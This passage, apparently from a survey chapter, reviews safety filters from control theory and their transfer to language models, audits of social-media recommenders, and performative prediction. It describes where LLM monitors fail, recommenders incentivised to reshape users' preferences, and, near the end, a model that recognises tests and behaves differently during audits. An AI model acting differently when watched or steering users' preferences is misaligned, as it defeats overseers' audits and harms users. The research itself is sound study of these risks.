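Few systems have a formula as simple as the car's. Reachability analysis computes the safe set numerically. Let $\ell(s)$ measure how far state $s$ is from failure, and let $V(s)$ be the closest the system will ever come to failure if it does its best to avoid it from now on. In discrete time,

$$V(s) = \min\Big\{\ell(s),\ \max_u V(s')\Big\},$$

where $s'$ is the state that action $u$ leads to. This resembles the Bellman equation, but it keeps the worst moment instead of adding up rewards. A program can solve for the safe set by marking all the failure states, then marking every state from which all actions lead to a marked state, and repeating until it finds no more. For the car, $V$ is simply $h$.

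The grid's size becomes a problem as variables are added. With 100 values for each variable, the car's two variables need 10,000 points. Wang, Cohen and colleagues use a racing vehicle with five variables in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026), which would need 10 billion points at the same resolution. For systems with many more variables, they recommend training a neural network to approximate $V$, but the approximation may wrongly mark a doomed state as safe.

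The simplest filter does not override the controller until $V$ reaches zero, and then it takes the best evasive action. It interferes as little as possible, but it intervenes abruptly, and the system can jerk back and forth if the controller keeps pushing towards the boundary.

Control barrier functions give a smoother filter. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) is an early paper on the modern method. The designer picks a margin $h$ that is negative in every forbidden state, and requires that it never fall faster than a fixed function of its current value allows:

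$$\dot h \ge -\alpha(h), \qquad \alpha(0) = 0,\quad \alpha \text{ increasing.}$$

The margin may shrink quickly while it is large, but not at all once it reaches zero. Mitio Nagumo proved in 1942 that a system can stay inside a set if, at each point on the boundary, it can avoid crossing.

If the car accelerates at $u$ (negative for braking), then $\dot h = -v(1 + u/a)$. With $\alpha(h) = \gamma h$, the condition becomes $u \le a(\gamma h/v - 1)$. The filter passes on the driver's action if it meets this limit and otherwise substitutes the nearest action that does. Full braking always meets the limit, so there is always an allowed action. At 20 m/s, with $a = 8$ m/s² and $\gamma = 1$ per second, the two filters compare as follows.

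| Distance to wall | Margin $h$ | Switching filter | Barrier filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 35 m | no limit | accelerate at 6 m/s² at most |
| 45 m | 20 m | no limit | do not accelerate |
| 35 m | 10 m | no limit | brake at 4 m/s² or more |
| 25 m | 0 m | brake at 8 m/s² | brake at 8 m/s² |

Finding $h$ is the hard part. The distance $d$ alone doesn't work, because $\dot d = -v$ and braking can't change the speed instantly. A car moving fast near the wall would violate the condition whatever it did. Wang, Cohen and colleagues point out that there is no universal recipe for $h$, and that the sets designers find are often smaller than the largest safe set.

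### Simple backups for complicated controllers

In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha described the Simplex architecture, in which a simple, well-understood controller takes over from a complicated one. According to Crenshaw (2008), whose dissertation Sha supervised, this gives a system the safety of the simple controller and the features of the complicated one.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but can't verify a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the items but not add, change or delete any, and then check that its output is in order, which is quick. If the check fails or time runs out, the slow program does the job. (GenProg's trick of returning an empty list wouldn't work here.)

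There is no simple test of whether a steering command is right, but engineers can check whether the simple controller could still recover after it. The Boeing 777 has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on control laws from the 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. Sha writes that, under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay in states where the secondary one could keep it stable.

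A filter can avoid computing the largest safe set by simulating a backup controller from the present state and checking whether the system reaches a state where it can safely remain, such as a parked position for a car or a circling pattern for an aeroplane. Later schemes for supervising untrusted language models also use a trusted component to check what an untrusted one proposes.

Shielding applies similar reasoning to systems that learn by trial and error. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues wrote the safety requirement in temporal logic and solved a game between the learner and an adversarial environment. The shield permits only actions after which the learner can still meet the requirement, whatever the environment does.

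In one example, an agent learns to run a hot-water tank cheaply. The tank holds 100 litres, and up to 1 litre a second flows out. When the inlet valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres a second flow in. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds. The shield comes from solving a game with 602 states. It prevents the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, since three seconds of inflow could add 6. It also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because three seconds with the valve closed could drain 3.

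A shield can give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, or let it choose freely and replace unsafe choices. If the learner gets the replacement's reward for its own unsafe choice, training doesn't discourage that choice, so the shield has to stay on afterward. Alshiekh and colleagues proved that their shields block an action only if it could lead to a violation in some environment consistent with their rough model. The guarantee no longer holds if the model is wrong, for example if a real water tank fills faster than the model allows.

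Work on shielding soon overlapped with AI safety research. Scott Niekum, a roboticist whom Quanta counted among alignment researchers, co-wrote the 2017 paper, and *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (2020) cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The demonstrations are still small. For example, *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a toolkit that computes a shield once, before training, and tests it on an agent that must avoid lava or a pursuer in a grid world.

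### Bajcsy and Fisac's case for filtering generative AI

In *Human-AI Safety*, Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) argued that a conversation is also a feedback loop, in which a harmless-looking output can lead to harm several steps later. In their example, a child asks a chatbot for help heating food. "Take a bowl" is harmless in itself, but the child may put a metal bowl in the microwave. A filter that looked ahead would change the advice to "take a microwave-safe bowl".

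They distinguish human values, which a system should promote as far as it can, from needs, which it must never violate. RLHF deals with values. Needs, such as avoiding injury or financial ruin, are hard constraints and define the failure set.

The state in their scheme is the AI's internal representation $z$ of the conversation and the world. The AI plays a game against an imaginary person who behaves as badly as the designers' assumptions allow:

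$$V(z_0) = \max_{\pi^{\text{AI}}}\ \min_{\pi^{\text{H}}}\ \min_{t \ge 0}\ \ell(z_t) .$$

Here $\pi^{\text{AI}}$ and $\pi^{\text{H}}$ are the policies of the AI and the person. A filter has a fallback policy, a monitor that checks whether the fallback could still keep the system safe after a proposed output, and a rule for replacing outputs that fail this check. Bajcsy and Fisac extended a theorem from control theory to this setting. If the monitor finds the starting state safe under the fallback policy, the filtered system stays out of the failure set for any outputs the AI proposes and any human behavior the assumptions allow.

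The theorem requires a correct monitor, which in practice would be a trained network. The researchers acknowledge that this will probably limit developers to statistical assurances for the foreseeable future, which would still allow very rare disasters.

### Experiments with text and with agents

In *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, Karnik and Bansal (2025) applied reachability to five open language models. They used the model's layer 20 activations for the latest token (a word or part of one) as the state, and counted text as a failure if a classifier trained on tweets rated it offensive. They trained a small network to predict from the activations whether the reply would become offensive. If it predicted an offensive reply, the filter tried small random changes to the activations and kept the one with the best predicted outcome.

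On Llama 2, one version of the monitor caught 98 per cent of offensive replies but raised a false alarm on 25 per cent of inoffensive ones. On one of the test sets, 14 per cent of the model's replies were offensive. At those rates, about six alarms in ten would be false.

On prompts that normally produced offensive replies, steering with this version made 54 per cent (Falcon) to 85 per cent (Qwen2) of replies inoffensive. Two earlier methods did so for 12 to 48 per cent. The steered replies were also less relevant to the prompts; one included a request to imagine being "in the shoes of a 5000mm snowstorm".

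Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, defined failure by what happens in the world rather than by the text. They trained ReGuard, a billion-parameter language model, to act as monitor and fallback. In their main test, it read a written description of a simulated road and chose whether to steer left, right or straight ahead. It learned from crashes in the simulator.

| What chose the steering | Reached the goal | Failed |
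|---|---|---|
| Filter with exact positions instead of text | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Model trained on another model's safety ratings | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

The two GPT models had no training on the task, so the gap doesn't show what a stronger model could do with preparation. The comparison with the model trained on safety ratings is more useful because it suggests that learning from consequences matters.

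ReGuard's monitor was too optimistic, flagging only 56 per cent of the actions that led its own fallback to fail. Bajcsy and Fisac's theorem depends on this check, so the theorem doesn't cover ReGuard.

Pandya and colleagues also tested a monitor that predicted only whether the next action would cause a crash. Adding a good fallback hardly helped, because the monitor was checking the constraint set and its warnings came too late.

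The other tests are weaker evidence. In one, a shopping agent had to get a cart under a $50 budget by removing at most five items. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, while the small model without safety training succeeded with five. In another, ReGuard advised a language model simulating a driver. The failure rate fell from 54.7 to 25.4 per cent, but ReGuard intervened at 62 per cent of steps. The researchers had also told ReGuard the correct action, so this test measured its ability to persuade a driver rather than to recognise danger.

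Barrier functions came to language models in a similar way. *BarrierSteer* (2026) treats classifiers of a model's activations as barrier functions and reports far fewer successful attacks. Its guarantees hold only if the classifiers capture the intended property. *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (2026) cites a 2025 conference paper on text generation by Paulo Tabuada, who also co-wrote the 2016 paper on barrier functions. Safety filters therefore count as absorbed into alignment research, largely because control researchers themselves applied the idea to language models. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, helped pay for Karnik and Bansal's work.

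### What a filter needs to know

The car's filter works because engineers can measure the state, define failure exactly and fall back on the brakes. The AI examples meet these conditions to very different degrees.

| System | State | Failure | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking car | distance and speed | touching the wall | brake |
| Shopping agent | the cart and the steps left | total over budget | remove large items |
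| Offensive text | activations for one token | a classifier's rating | alter the activations |
| Chatbot advising a child | the conversation, but not the kitchen | violating any critical need | more careful advice, if the child follows it |

A language model's exact state is available, but it grows with every word. Karnik and Bansal replaced it with the activations for one token, which leave out much of the earlier context. Two conversations could match on those activations and still continue differently, so a set defined by them may not be invariant. Their method also predicts what the model will do if nobody intervenes, but a state that would lead to failure without intervention may still be recoverable with it.

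The chatbot's problem is worse because the bowl and the child's intentions are outside the conversation. Bajcsy and Fisac define failure in terms of what the AI believes, and admit that a chatbot may not notice the hurt caused by a racist remark, so their theorem could hold throughout a conversation that harmed someone. The theorem also requires a limit on how people behave. If the imaginary child may do anything, including ignoring the advice, no reply is safe and the safe set is empty. A tighter limit makes filtering possible, but the guarantee then fails for any real child who exceeds it.

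Failure is easy to define when it means a collision or an overspent budget. For broader harms, Bajcsy and Fisac suggest drawing on written rules, the common sense of language models and feedback from individual users. Each of these gives only a proxy for harm, and steering a system towards the best score on a proxy can produce outputs that score well but are still harmful, as in reward over-optimisation. Karnik and Bansal measured success with the same classifier that had defined failure in training, so their safety figures couldn't show whether harmful text had fooled it.

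Refusing to answer is often a safe fallback for a chatbot, since a model that has stopped writing adds nothing further. But refusal can't take back earlier advice, and silence may be dangerous for a user in crisis. Pandya and colleagues show why refusal is a worse fallback for agents, since a car whose control system declines to steer at high speed still crashes. Similarly, an agent halfway through moving records between two databases can't stop safely unless its developers have provided for it, for example by keeping the old copy until the new one is complete.

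## Auditing recommender systems from the outside

A safety filter works only if its designers can measure a system's state and override its actions. People outside a social media company can't do either with its recommender, so they have to infer its effects on users from whatever recommendations they can see.

Billions of people use platforms that order posts and videos largely by how likely each user is to click, comment, share or keep watching. The recommender treats these actions as a proxy for what people value, much as RLHF uses people's choices, but someone may follow a quarrel for an hour and wish afterwards that she had gone to bed. The company earns money from that hour either way, so it has little reason to check whether users value what they engage with, or to publish what it finds.

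An early case involved SABRE, an American Airlines system that travel agents used to book flights on many airlines. The airline's staff noticed that agents tended to pick the first flight listed, so they adjusted the ranking to favour American. Agents and competitors then noticed that the first flight was often much longer and more expensive than the alternatives. In 1984 US regulators ordered reservation systems to disclose their ranking criteria and the weight of each.

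Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) argued in *Auditing Algorithms* that almost any ranking algorithm may deserve outside scrutiny, even if nobody meant harm. They used an example from YouTube, where in 2012 some uploaders put pictures of their cleavage on their videos and labelled the videos as replies to popular clips, many of them about news. The label made YouTube's recommender more likely to show the uploaders' videos next. A single viewer couldn't have recognised this as a pattern, because one odd recommendation can have many causes.

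### Audit designs

Sandvig and colleagues took their method from research on discrimination. In the 1970s economists at the US housing department developed audits to detect racial discrimination by landlords. In a common later version, researchers send employers equivalent job applications, some from "Emily" and some from "Lakisha". Since only the name differs, a difference in the replies is evidence of discrimination.

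The first five designs in the table come from the 2014 paper, and researchers have since added the others.

| Design | What the auditor does | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Code audit | reads the ranking program | how it behaves with real data |
| Survey or donated data | asks users what they saw, or collects it from their browsers | whether the recommender or the user's own taste caused it |
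| Scraping | sends the platform many automatic queries | whether users see the same results |
| Scripted accounts ("sock puppets") | programs accounts to act like users | whether any real user behaves like the script |
| Crowdsourced audit | hires people as testers | whether their behaviour resembles ordinary use |
| Counterfactual bots | copies a real user's history, then tries different next steps | how a person would react to what the bot sees |
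| Platform holdout | compares users with and without the ranking | how far one group's feeds affect the other's |
| Re-ranked live feed | changes what consenting users see and surveys them | what would happen if everyone's feed changed |

Sandvig and colleagues expected little from auditing a recommender by reading its code. Reddit had published part of its ranking code, but expert programmers disagreed publicly about what that part did. Rankings also depend on personal data, so any harm may come from the code and the data together.

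A lawyer had told one member of the team that scraping was almost certainly illegal under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The team therefore preferred to hire human testers, though they admitted it seemed absurd for the same clicks to be legal only if a person made them. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, later described six methods for regulators: the same five designs, plus audits through an API, the interface a platform provides for other people's programs.

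### Twitter's unranked one per cent

When Twitter started to rank its home feed by machine learning in 2016, it left a random 1 per cent of users with the old feed, which showed the newest posts first. Huszár, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, compared these users with a sample of those who had the ranked feed. For any set of tweets, they measured

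$$\text{amplification} = \frac{\text{share of ranked-feed users who saw one}}{\text{share of chronological-feed users who saw one}} - 1 ,$$

so 100 per cent means that ranking doubled the tweets' reach.

"Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter" studied 3,634 accounts belonging to legislators in seven countries over four and a half months of 2020. In six countries, Twitter's ranking amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one. The gap was widest in Canada (167 per cent for the Conservatives, 43 for the Liberals) and Britain (176 for the Conservatives, 112 for Labour). In Germany the difference wasn't significant.

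The study also found that ranking generally amplified far-left and far-right parties less than moderate ones, contrary to a common belief. Individual politicians' amplification did not depend on their party. Parties' total amplification can still differ, because it also depends on how much their members' audiences overlap. For example, if two politicians from the same party reach the same 10 people on chronological feeds, but each reaches a different 20 people on ranked feeds, each has an amplification of 100 per cent. Their party's reach, however, grows from 10 people to 40, an amplification of 300 per cent.

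Only Twitter could have run this experiment, and most of the researchers worked there. Their employment is less of a concern because the result was unflattering to the company. A bigger problem is that users with chronological feeds still saw posts shared by users with ranked feeds. Huszár and colleagues expected this to make the measured differences too small. The study also measured what people saw but not whether it changed them.

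### Bots that copy real viewers

Newspapers and researchers had long suspected YouTube of leading viewers to extreme videos. Some had tested this with scripted accounts that clicked on whatever YouTube recommended, and found politically slanted recommendations. But these tests couldn't show that the recommender was responsible, because they didn't compare its recommendations with what a viewer with the same history would have chosen for himself. Those choices might have been even more slanted.

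*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) used the browsing records of real Americans to compare what people chose to watch with what YouTube recommended. Four bots watched the same 60 videos that one person had watched, so YouTube had the same information about each bot. One bot then watched that person's next 60 videos. Of the other three, one followed the top sidebar recommendation, one a random sidebar recommendation, and one a random homepage recommendation. The researchers did this for 125 people, deliberately including 93 who watched mostly far-right videos, although only about 1 per cent of all the histories fit that description.

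On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the person had. The gap was small for centrist viewers and large for people who watched the most far-right videos. In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar within 30 videos, but lasted longer on the homepage.

This is good evidence that YouTube in the early 2020s did not push passive viewers towards extremes. It is weaker evidence about what people would watch without a recommender, because the human histories already include clicks on recommendations. If someone always picks the most extreme of 30 suggestions, this design attributes the choice to his own taste, even if he would never have found those videos by himself. YouTube had also changed its algorithm substantially in 2019, so the results don't rule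 out that the earlier version pushed viewers towards extremes.

### The 2020 election experiments

Around the 2020 US election, Meta let outside academics run experiments on Facebook and Instagram. In one, described in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave a random group of users chronological feeds for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content there. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content. Their political knowledge and polarisation did not change significantly.

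Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested the echo chamber idea on 23,377 Facebook users. They cut the share of posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups from 53.7 to 36.2 per cent. None of eight attitude measures changed, including affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. Another team removed reshared posts from people's feeds. This lowered the share of untrustworthy news from 6.2 to 2.5 per cent, according to Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, and again left polarisation unchanged.

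These are large, careful experiments, and their null results count against any simple story in which the feed makes people hate each other. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary), but they could have missed smaller ones.

The comparison group's feed in the chronological-feed experiment also changed partway through. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta made 63 emergency changes to its ranking around the election to reduce misinformation. In separate data, they found that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24 per cent during that period. Guess and colleagues reported that the ranked feed contained 40.9 per cent less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. If the emergency changes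 caused the whole 24 per cent drop, the figure for Facebook's normal ranking would be nearer 22 per cent ($1 - 0.591/0.76$). This correction is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and the election itself may have changed what people posted.

Under the terms of the partnership, the academics took no money from Meta and had the final say over the analysis, and Meta couldn't block publication. Michael Wagner, the professor appointed to observe the project, called the studies rigorous but concluded that Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence.

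### Changing the feed without the company

A browser extension lets researchers reorder a feed without the company's permission by intercepting it on its way to the user's screen. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used one on X, formerly Twitter, with 1,256 people before the 2024 election (*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*). A language model picked out posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic rules. For a week, some users saw far fewer of these posts and others saw more.

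Users who saw fewer of the posts ended the week 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale of 0 to 100, and those who saw more ended 2.5 degrees cooler. Each result only just reached significance, but they came from separate experiments and point in opposite directions, as expected if the posts affect how users feel about the other party. Likes, shares and time on X did not change significantly.

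Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, found a possible reason why the Meta experiments had found no effect. In 2023 they paid 4,965 X users to keep either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Switching users from the chronological feed to the ranked one made their views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations more conservative. For example, 25 per cent of them called the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the ranking off had no measurable effect on people who had been using the ranked feed.

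Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the ranking leads people to follow new accounts, which they keep following after it is switched off. Among users who switched it on, 11.7 per cent followed a conservative account, compared with 8.0 per cent of those who didn't. If they are right, an experiment that only switches a ranking off, like that of Guess and colleagues, can miss an effect that has already happened. But users had chosen their original feeds, so those who started with the ranking may also differ from those who started without it in how easily they are swayed. Neither switching the ranking on nor switching it off affected partisanship or affective polarisation, which is consistent with the Meta studies.

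The largest of the independent experiments came from a safety organisation, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Stuart Russell founded at Berkeley. It invited researchers to submit ranking algorithms that might improve relations between groups. Its announcement, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2024), put the cost of testing each one at about $50,000. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) altered the Facebook, X and Reddit feeds of 9,386 people for up to six months around the 2024 election, and report the results in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*.

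Stray and colleagues tested three winners of the contest and two algorithms of their own. Taken together, the five algorithms reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by 1.5 degrees, partly because people cooled towards their own side. The study found no effect on support for partisan violence, empathy with the other side, well-being or knowledge of the news. Even the algorithm that added posts from reliable news sources did not make people better informed. It reduced polarisation by 0.044 standard deviations, but its users reported worse experiences on the platforms.

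The two studies don't contradict each other, because an effect of 0.027 is less than a quarter of the smallest effect that Nyhan and colleagues could exclude. Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5 degrees to two and a half years of rising polarisation in the United States. The comparison sounds impressive mainly because the yearly rise is small. But they could change only desktop feeds, and most people use social media on their phones, so a platform that made the same change everywhere might have a larger effect.

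The new rankings lowered daily use of Facebook by 0.37 minutes but raised daily use of X by 0.32 minutes. If X's own ranking had already maximized time on the site, no other ranking could have increased it. So X was either optimizing for something else or not optimizing very well for time, and there may be changes that suit both users and the company.

### Predictions that come true because someone made them

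None of these experiments follows a recommender as it learns from the behaviour it has caused. Suppose users like two videos equally, and by chance six of the first ten clicks go to A. The recommender then lists A first. If whichever video is listed first gets 70 per cent of clicks, then after another hundred clicks A leads by 76 to 34, and the recommender has what looks like strong evidence that A is better.

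*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney et al., 2017) simulates the feedback loop that arises when a recommender is trained on data it has influenced. Each simulated user had a true liking for every item but knew it only imperfectly, and items near the top of the list got more attention. In the simulations, the loop made users' behaviour more alike without a matching gain in how much they liked what they chose. *T-RECS* (2021) presents a toolkit for such simulations and isolates the loop by comparing a recommender that learns once with one that keeps retraining.

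A simulation shows only what follows from its assumptions. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) tested some similar assumptions on people in a controlled experiment. Personalising a ranking and rewarding engagement together made audiences more polarised and their choices more extreme. This supports the mechanism, though the experiment used an artificial platform.

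Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave the loop a general theory. Let a model have parameters $\theta$, and let $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ be the distribution of data that arises once people live with its predictions. The model's real average loss is

$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\big[\ell(Z;\theta)\big],$$

in which $\theta$ appears twice, because the model both makes the prediction and influences the outcome. A model is stable if retraining it on the data it produces gives the same model again. It is optimal if no other model has a lower $\text{PR}$.

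Their example of a biased coin carries over to a recommender. Suppose a site predicts that a football fan will click on a football post with probability $0.5+\theta$. A higher prediction earns the post a better position, so the true probability is $0.7+0.2\theta$. Retraining sets the prediction equal to the click rate it observes:

$$\theta \leftarrow 0.2 + 0.2\,\theta \;\Rightarrow\; \theta_{\text{stable}} = \frac{0.2}{1-0.2} = 0.25, \qquad\text{but}\qquad \theta_{\text{optimal}} = \frac{0.2}{1-2(0.2)} \approx 0.33 .$$

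| Model | Predicted click rate | Actual click rate | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 75.0% | 75.0% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

The optimal model scores better than the stable model, which is perfectly calibrated, because its exaggerated predictions make fans click more, and that makes them easier to predict. Squared error is the Brier score, which rewards honest forecasts only if the forecast does not affect the event.

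Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a stable point if the loss is smooth and curves upwards strongly enough, and small changes to the model affect behaviour only slightly. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the result to all continual learning methods whose average regret shrinks to zero, which include many standard methods.

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that the stable point can even be the worst one. Suppose a feed has a political slant $\theta$ and a loss of $\theta^2/2 - z\theta$, where $z$ is the audience's own slant. If the audience's slant moves toward the feed's, so that $z = 0.7\theta$, each retraining multiplies the feed's slant by 0.7 and it fades to zero. But the loss with the drift included is $-0.2\theta^2$, which is highest at zero. The company would have a lower loss with a strong slant in either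 direction, which would shift its audience the same way.

### Systems that change what their users want

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) describes a recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by learning what users like or by changing users so that they are easier to predict. The second is close to what safety researchers fear. An incentive is hidden, in the paper's terms, if the learner behaves as if it weren't there. According to the paper, a change in the training method can lead the learner to act on such an incentive.

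In the football example, ordinary retraining takes the fans' behaviour as given and stops at 0.25, so the incentive stays hidden. A learner that accounted for its own influence would continue to 0.33. Much of the research on performative prediction aims for that optimum, but the safety paper considers moving to it the hazard. They differ over whose loss counts, since reducing the site's error does not benefit the fan.

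*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) separates learning, which fits a model to people as they are, from steering, which moves people towards the model. It reviews performative power, a measure of how far a platform can steer people. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) discusses the theory's resemblance to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, but denies that the theory merely repackages that law.

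"Performative Prediction", by Perdomo and colleagues, and the paper on hidden incentives appeared within a year of each other, so neither was a rediscovery of the other. Perdomo and colleagues relate their work to research on drifting data, strategic behaviour, fairness and causal inference. They mention no AI safety research, although Russell's centre was at the same university.

Safety researchers went further on the question of which changes in people are bad. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), which Russell co-wrote, trains a model of how users' preferences respond to recommendations. A designer can then estimate the shift a recommender would cause before releasing it, and penalise it for moving people too far from where they would otherwise have gone. The penalty worked in simulations, where the results could be checked against users'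 true preferences, which aren't available in real life.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) formally models a reward function that depends on a person's current preferences, which the system can alter. Suppose a woman dislikes conspiracy videos (−1 point a day) but comes to enjoy them after ten days of watching (+1 a day). Over 100 days, the conspiracy videos score −10 + 90 = 80 points by the preferences she has at the time, while ordinary videos at half a point a day score 50. A system that maximises her satisfaction at the time will therefore show her the conspiracy videos and change her preferences. Judged by her original preferences, those 100 days score −100, but a system that had to follow them could never introduce her to opera if she disliked it at first. The paper compares eight definitions of alignment and finds that each either permits some undesirable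 influence or is too cautious to be practical.

So far the audits give little support to Russell's argument that recommenders make people more extreme, and so easier to predict. Twitter's ranking did not favour extreme parties, YouTube recommended milder videos than its most partisan viewers chose, and X's ranking shifted opinions without increasing polarisation. None of the studies measured whether users became more predictable, so they are stronger evidence against the outcome Russell expected than against the incentive he described. The lasting changes in whom people follow on X suggest that a recommender can alter its future data, whether or not this helps it meet its objective.

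### From platforms to language models

AI auditing openly builds on this work. Lecture slides by Penn HCI, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, trace it from tests of employers, through a 2013 study by Latanya Sweeney, to the designs of Sandvig and colleagues. Sweeney found that Google's advertisements were 25 per cent more likely to suggest an arrest record for names that sounded Black. Auditors of language models likewise send two prompts that differ only in a name. AI auditing has absorbed this part of the method, though more through researchers on fairness and AI ethics than through the safety field.

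The feed experiments reached the safety field directly, since Russell's centre ran the largest of the independent ones. Their lesson for language models is that testing outputs isn't enough. Collecting a chatbot's answers, like a scraping audit, records what the system produces but not how it affects people. To find out whether a chatbot changes its users' opinions, researchers would have to randomly assign people to different versions of it, including people who had never used one, and follow them for weeks. Otherwise they might repeat the mistake of removing an influence after it had already changed people's opinions.

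*Auditing Algorithms* (Metaxa, Park and colleagues, 2021) describes the content that platforms select as dynamic and ephemeral, so an auditor can seldom repeat a test under the same conditions. Repeating a test is easier with a language model, because an auditor can give a model with fixed weights the same prompt a thousand times. But if the developer updates the model during the audit, as Meta updated its ranking in 2020, the auditor can no longer directly compare results from before and after the update.

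Auditors' independence varies in similar ways for recommender systems and language models. A developer that tests its own model is in the same position as Twitter. An outside evaluator working by agreement with the developer is closer to the academics who worked with Meta, who were free to publish but depended on the company for access. Gauthier and colleagues needed no agreement because X already let its users choose between feeds. An auditor of language models can also test the public product without an agreement, but can't see versions the company hasn't released.

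The European Union's Digital Services Act can supply some of the missing access by letting approved researchers request data from very large platforms and search engines to study risks to society. Bagchi and colleagues thought the act could make independent audits possible if properly enforced. They wrote this after X and Reddit had restricted access to their data and Facebook had stopped updating the dataset they used. The act applies to online services, so it helps an auditor of a language model only where the model is part of a covered service.

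Even an auditor with full access has to worry about being noticed. Sandvig and colleagues observed that an audit works only if its subjects don't know about it, which is why landlords never gave consent. Bagchi and colleagues warned that a platform could improve its algorithm while researchers were watching and change it back later. People at the company would have to decide to do that. But a language model processes every test itself, so if it has learned to distinguish tests from ordinary use, it may behave differently during tests without anyone at the company deciding that it should.

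Hosseinmardi and colleagues' bots copied real viewing histories, which made them harder for YouTube to tell apart from real users than bots following an invented script. An auditor could likewise make tests harder to recognise by building them from real conversations, with the users' permission. That works best for common requests. The most dangerous ones are rare in real use, so the auditor has to invent them, which makes them easier to recognise.

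## Why some results crossed into the safety field and others did not

Audit methods reached AI mostly through researchers on fairness and AI ethics, who seldom work with safety researchers. People have measured the gap between these two fields more thoroughly than any other. Those measurements show how far apart two groups can be while studying the same systems, but they are less useful for explaining why Bradley and Terry's formula became standard in the safety field while Doyle's counterexample did not reach it.

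### Measuring the gap

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) selected 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They sorted the authors by the vocabulary of their papers and mapped who had written with whom. In 83.1 per cent of collaborations, both people belonged to the same camp. If the same people had paired up at random, the figure would have been about 51 per cent.

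The separation may be weaker than this suggests, because 2,328 of the 4,564 authors in the network used both vocabularies and belonged to neither camp. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5 per cent of safety authors' collaborations stayed within safety and 68.2 per cent of ethics authors' stayed within ethics. These rates imply 36 links between the camps and 77 within ethics for every 100 within safety, so 177 of 213 links, or 83.1 per cent, stay within a camp. The three figures are therefore consistent with a count that leaves out the mixed authors, who are the most likely to connect the two fields.

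Roytburg and Miller's abstract also attributes more than 85 per cent of the connections between the fields to 5 per cent of papers, but their results section gives this figure for authors. The best-connected 5 per cent of authors lie on 88.1 per cent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4 per cent, so nearly all of this concentration comes from a few people having many co-authors and would appear however one divided the network.

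A later study, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), used a language model to score 1,780 safety papers and 1,775 ethics papers on how far each engaged with the other field and combined the two fields' concerns. The study classed 95.4 per cent of the papers as "disengaged". Sixty per cent of the safety papers and 75 per cent of the ethics papers never mentioned the other field.

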